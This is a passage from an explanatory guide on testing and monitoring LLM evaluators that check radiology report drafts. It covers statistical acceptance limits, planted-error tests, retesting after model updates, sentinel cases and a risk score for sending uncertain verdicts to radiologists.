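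The whole 90% confidence interval for the average score change must lie within ±2 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, 200 studies give an interval of about ±1.2 points, so a hospital passes only if its measured average shift is less than about 0.8 points in either direction. Individual scores may change much more, as long as the changes don't affect alerts.

The sensitivity test uses the 300 drafts without significant errors. For each draft, the tester plants the same error in the original reference and in one approved rewording, using 60 errors of each kind (side, negation, size, certainty and omission). If the evaluator misses eight of the 300 errors, the tester can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of such errors. However, if all eight were changes in certainty, the evaluator would have missed 13% of that kind, so the plan allows no more than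 three misses of any one kind. The tester also edits 100 drafts to match the altered references and checks that the evaluator accepts them.

### What happens after a failure

The signatories should agree on the consequences before the test, when nobody knows which limits will cause trouble.

If the evaluator loses too many alerts or misses too many planted errors, a radiologist compares every draft with the final report instead of letting the evaluator choose which cases to review. If it raises too many false alerts, the hospitals can use it only if the signatories agree in writing to staff the extra reviews. If it fails only the score limit, the hospitals can use its alerts but can't use its scores to compare sites or months.

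After a repair, the tester needs new studies, because a developer who has seen the original 600 can fix the failures in those studies without improving the evaluator in general. The International Network similarly calls tuning prompts and settings on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

An evaluator that passes can then run in what *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* calls silent mode, where it grades real cases but clinicians don't see the results and care doesn't change. This can reveal problems that don't appear in archived reports, such as a new reporting template or a delay in receiving the final report.

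### Retesting after the model changes

A pass applies only to the exact evaluator that the hospitals tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges of the same answers. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

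The benefit of a larger model also depended on the task. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 46% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 68% with the largest. On PandaLM, which covers more general instructions, accuracy was 78% with the smallest and 77% with the largest.

Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. But an upgrade, like rewording, can change which patients' reports raise an alert without changing overall accuracy. Newer releases also remained sensitive to order. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest tested, changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Yang, Hou and Yang did not reword references, so it is unknown how an upgrade affects stability under rewording.

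Switching to a cheaper model from the same company can matter even more. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), kappa on a set of hard comparisons was 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.782 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.653 for Haiku 4.5. Accuracy did not fully predict stability, since Kimi K2.5 had a lower kappa than Opus, at 0.720, but was less affected by the order of the answers.

The hospitals should therefore repeat the whole test whenever they change the model, the instruction, the settings or the code that interprets the output. When they adopt a new reporting template, they should retest the affected style.

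Li, Akhtar and colleagues note that companies often update their models without notice, and the International Network warns that the same model can perform differently when another provider runs it. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend fixing the model version and regularly grading a set of sentinel cases, whose correct results the hospital already knows. In their framework, a deviation of more than 5% from the baseline triggers an alert.

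If a silent update changes 5% of verdicts at random, 50 sentinel cases have a 92% chance of including at least one changed verdict. But if random variation alone changes 4% of verdicts, the same set has an 87% chance of showing a change even without an update. Using only cases with very stable verdicts reduces this problem, but those may be the easiest cases, and so the least likely to change after an update. A better approach is to include some difficult cases, with both original and reworded references, and grade each several times.

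### Sending unstable verdicts to a person

A test estimates how often verdicts change, but a hospital also needs to know which verdicts to doubt. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* introduces a risk score for the verdicts of a panel of LLM judges. The score can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and it combines three signals. The first is the panel's overall uncertainty. The second is high when individual judges are uncertain or when their confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict. The third is how much the judges' preferences shift when the order of the answers is swapped or the grading instructions change.

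Each signal becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, based on a separate set of items. With u, c and s for the three percentiles, the score is

risk = 1 − ∛((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s))

An item with percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754 gets a risk of 0.79. A very high value on one signal can produce a high risk on its own. In one case, every judge chose the same wrong answer, so counting votes didn't reveal a problem. But the panel's sensitivity to altered conditions was near the top of the range, so the verdict got a risk of 0.97.

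The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong, first for all items and then for the half with the lowest risk scores.

| Dataset | Errors, all verdicts | Errors, lowest-risk half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% |

The error rate, averaged over the five datasets, is 27% for all verdicts and 15% for the lowest-risk half. A simpler score, based only on the panel's average uncertainty, achieves 17%, so most of the improvement doesn't require the more elaborate method. Even the lowest-risk verdicts contain too many errors for a hospital to accept automatically, so the score is more useful for deciding which cases a person should check first.

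None of the five datasets consists of clinical reports, and the experiment did not reword references. A hospital could still apply the idea by grading each draft against the final report and two variants of it, then sending the case to a radiologist if any of the three gradings raises an alert. The safest variants for nightly use come from rules that experts have already approved, such as a list of unambiguous abbreviations. Grading three times would produce more false alerts. If each grading wrongly flags 4% of acceptable drafts, the three together could wrongly flag up to 12%.

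This procedure can't catch an error that the evaluator misses in every wording, because all three verdicts agree. So radiologists also need to check a random sample of the drafts that raised no alert. If they find no serious errors in 300 such drafts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all drafts without an alert contain one.
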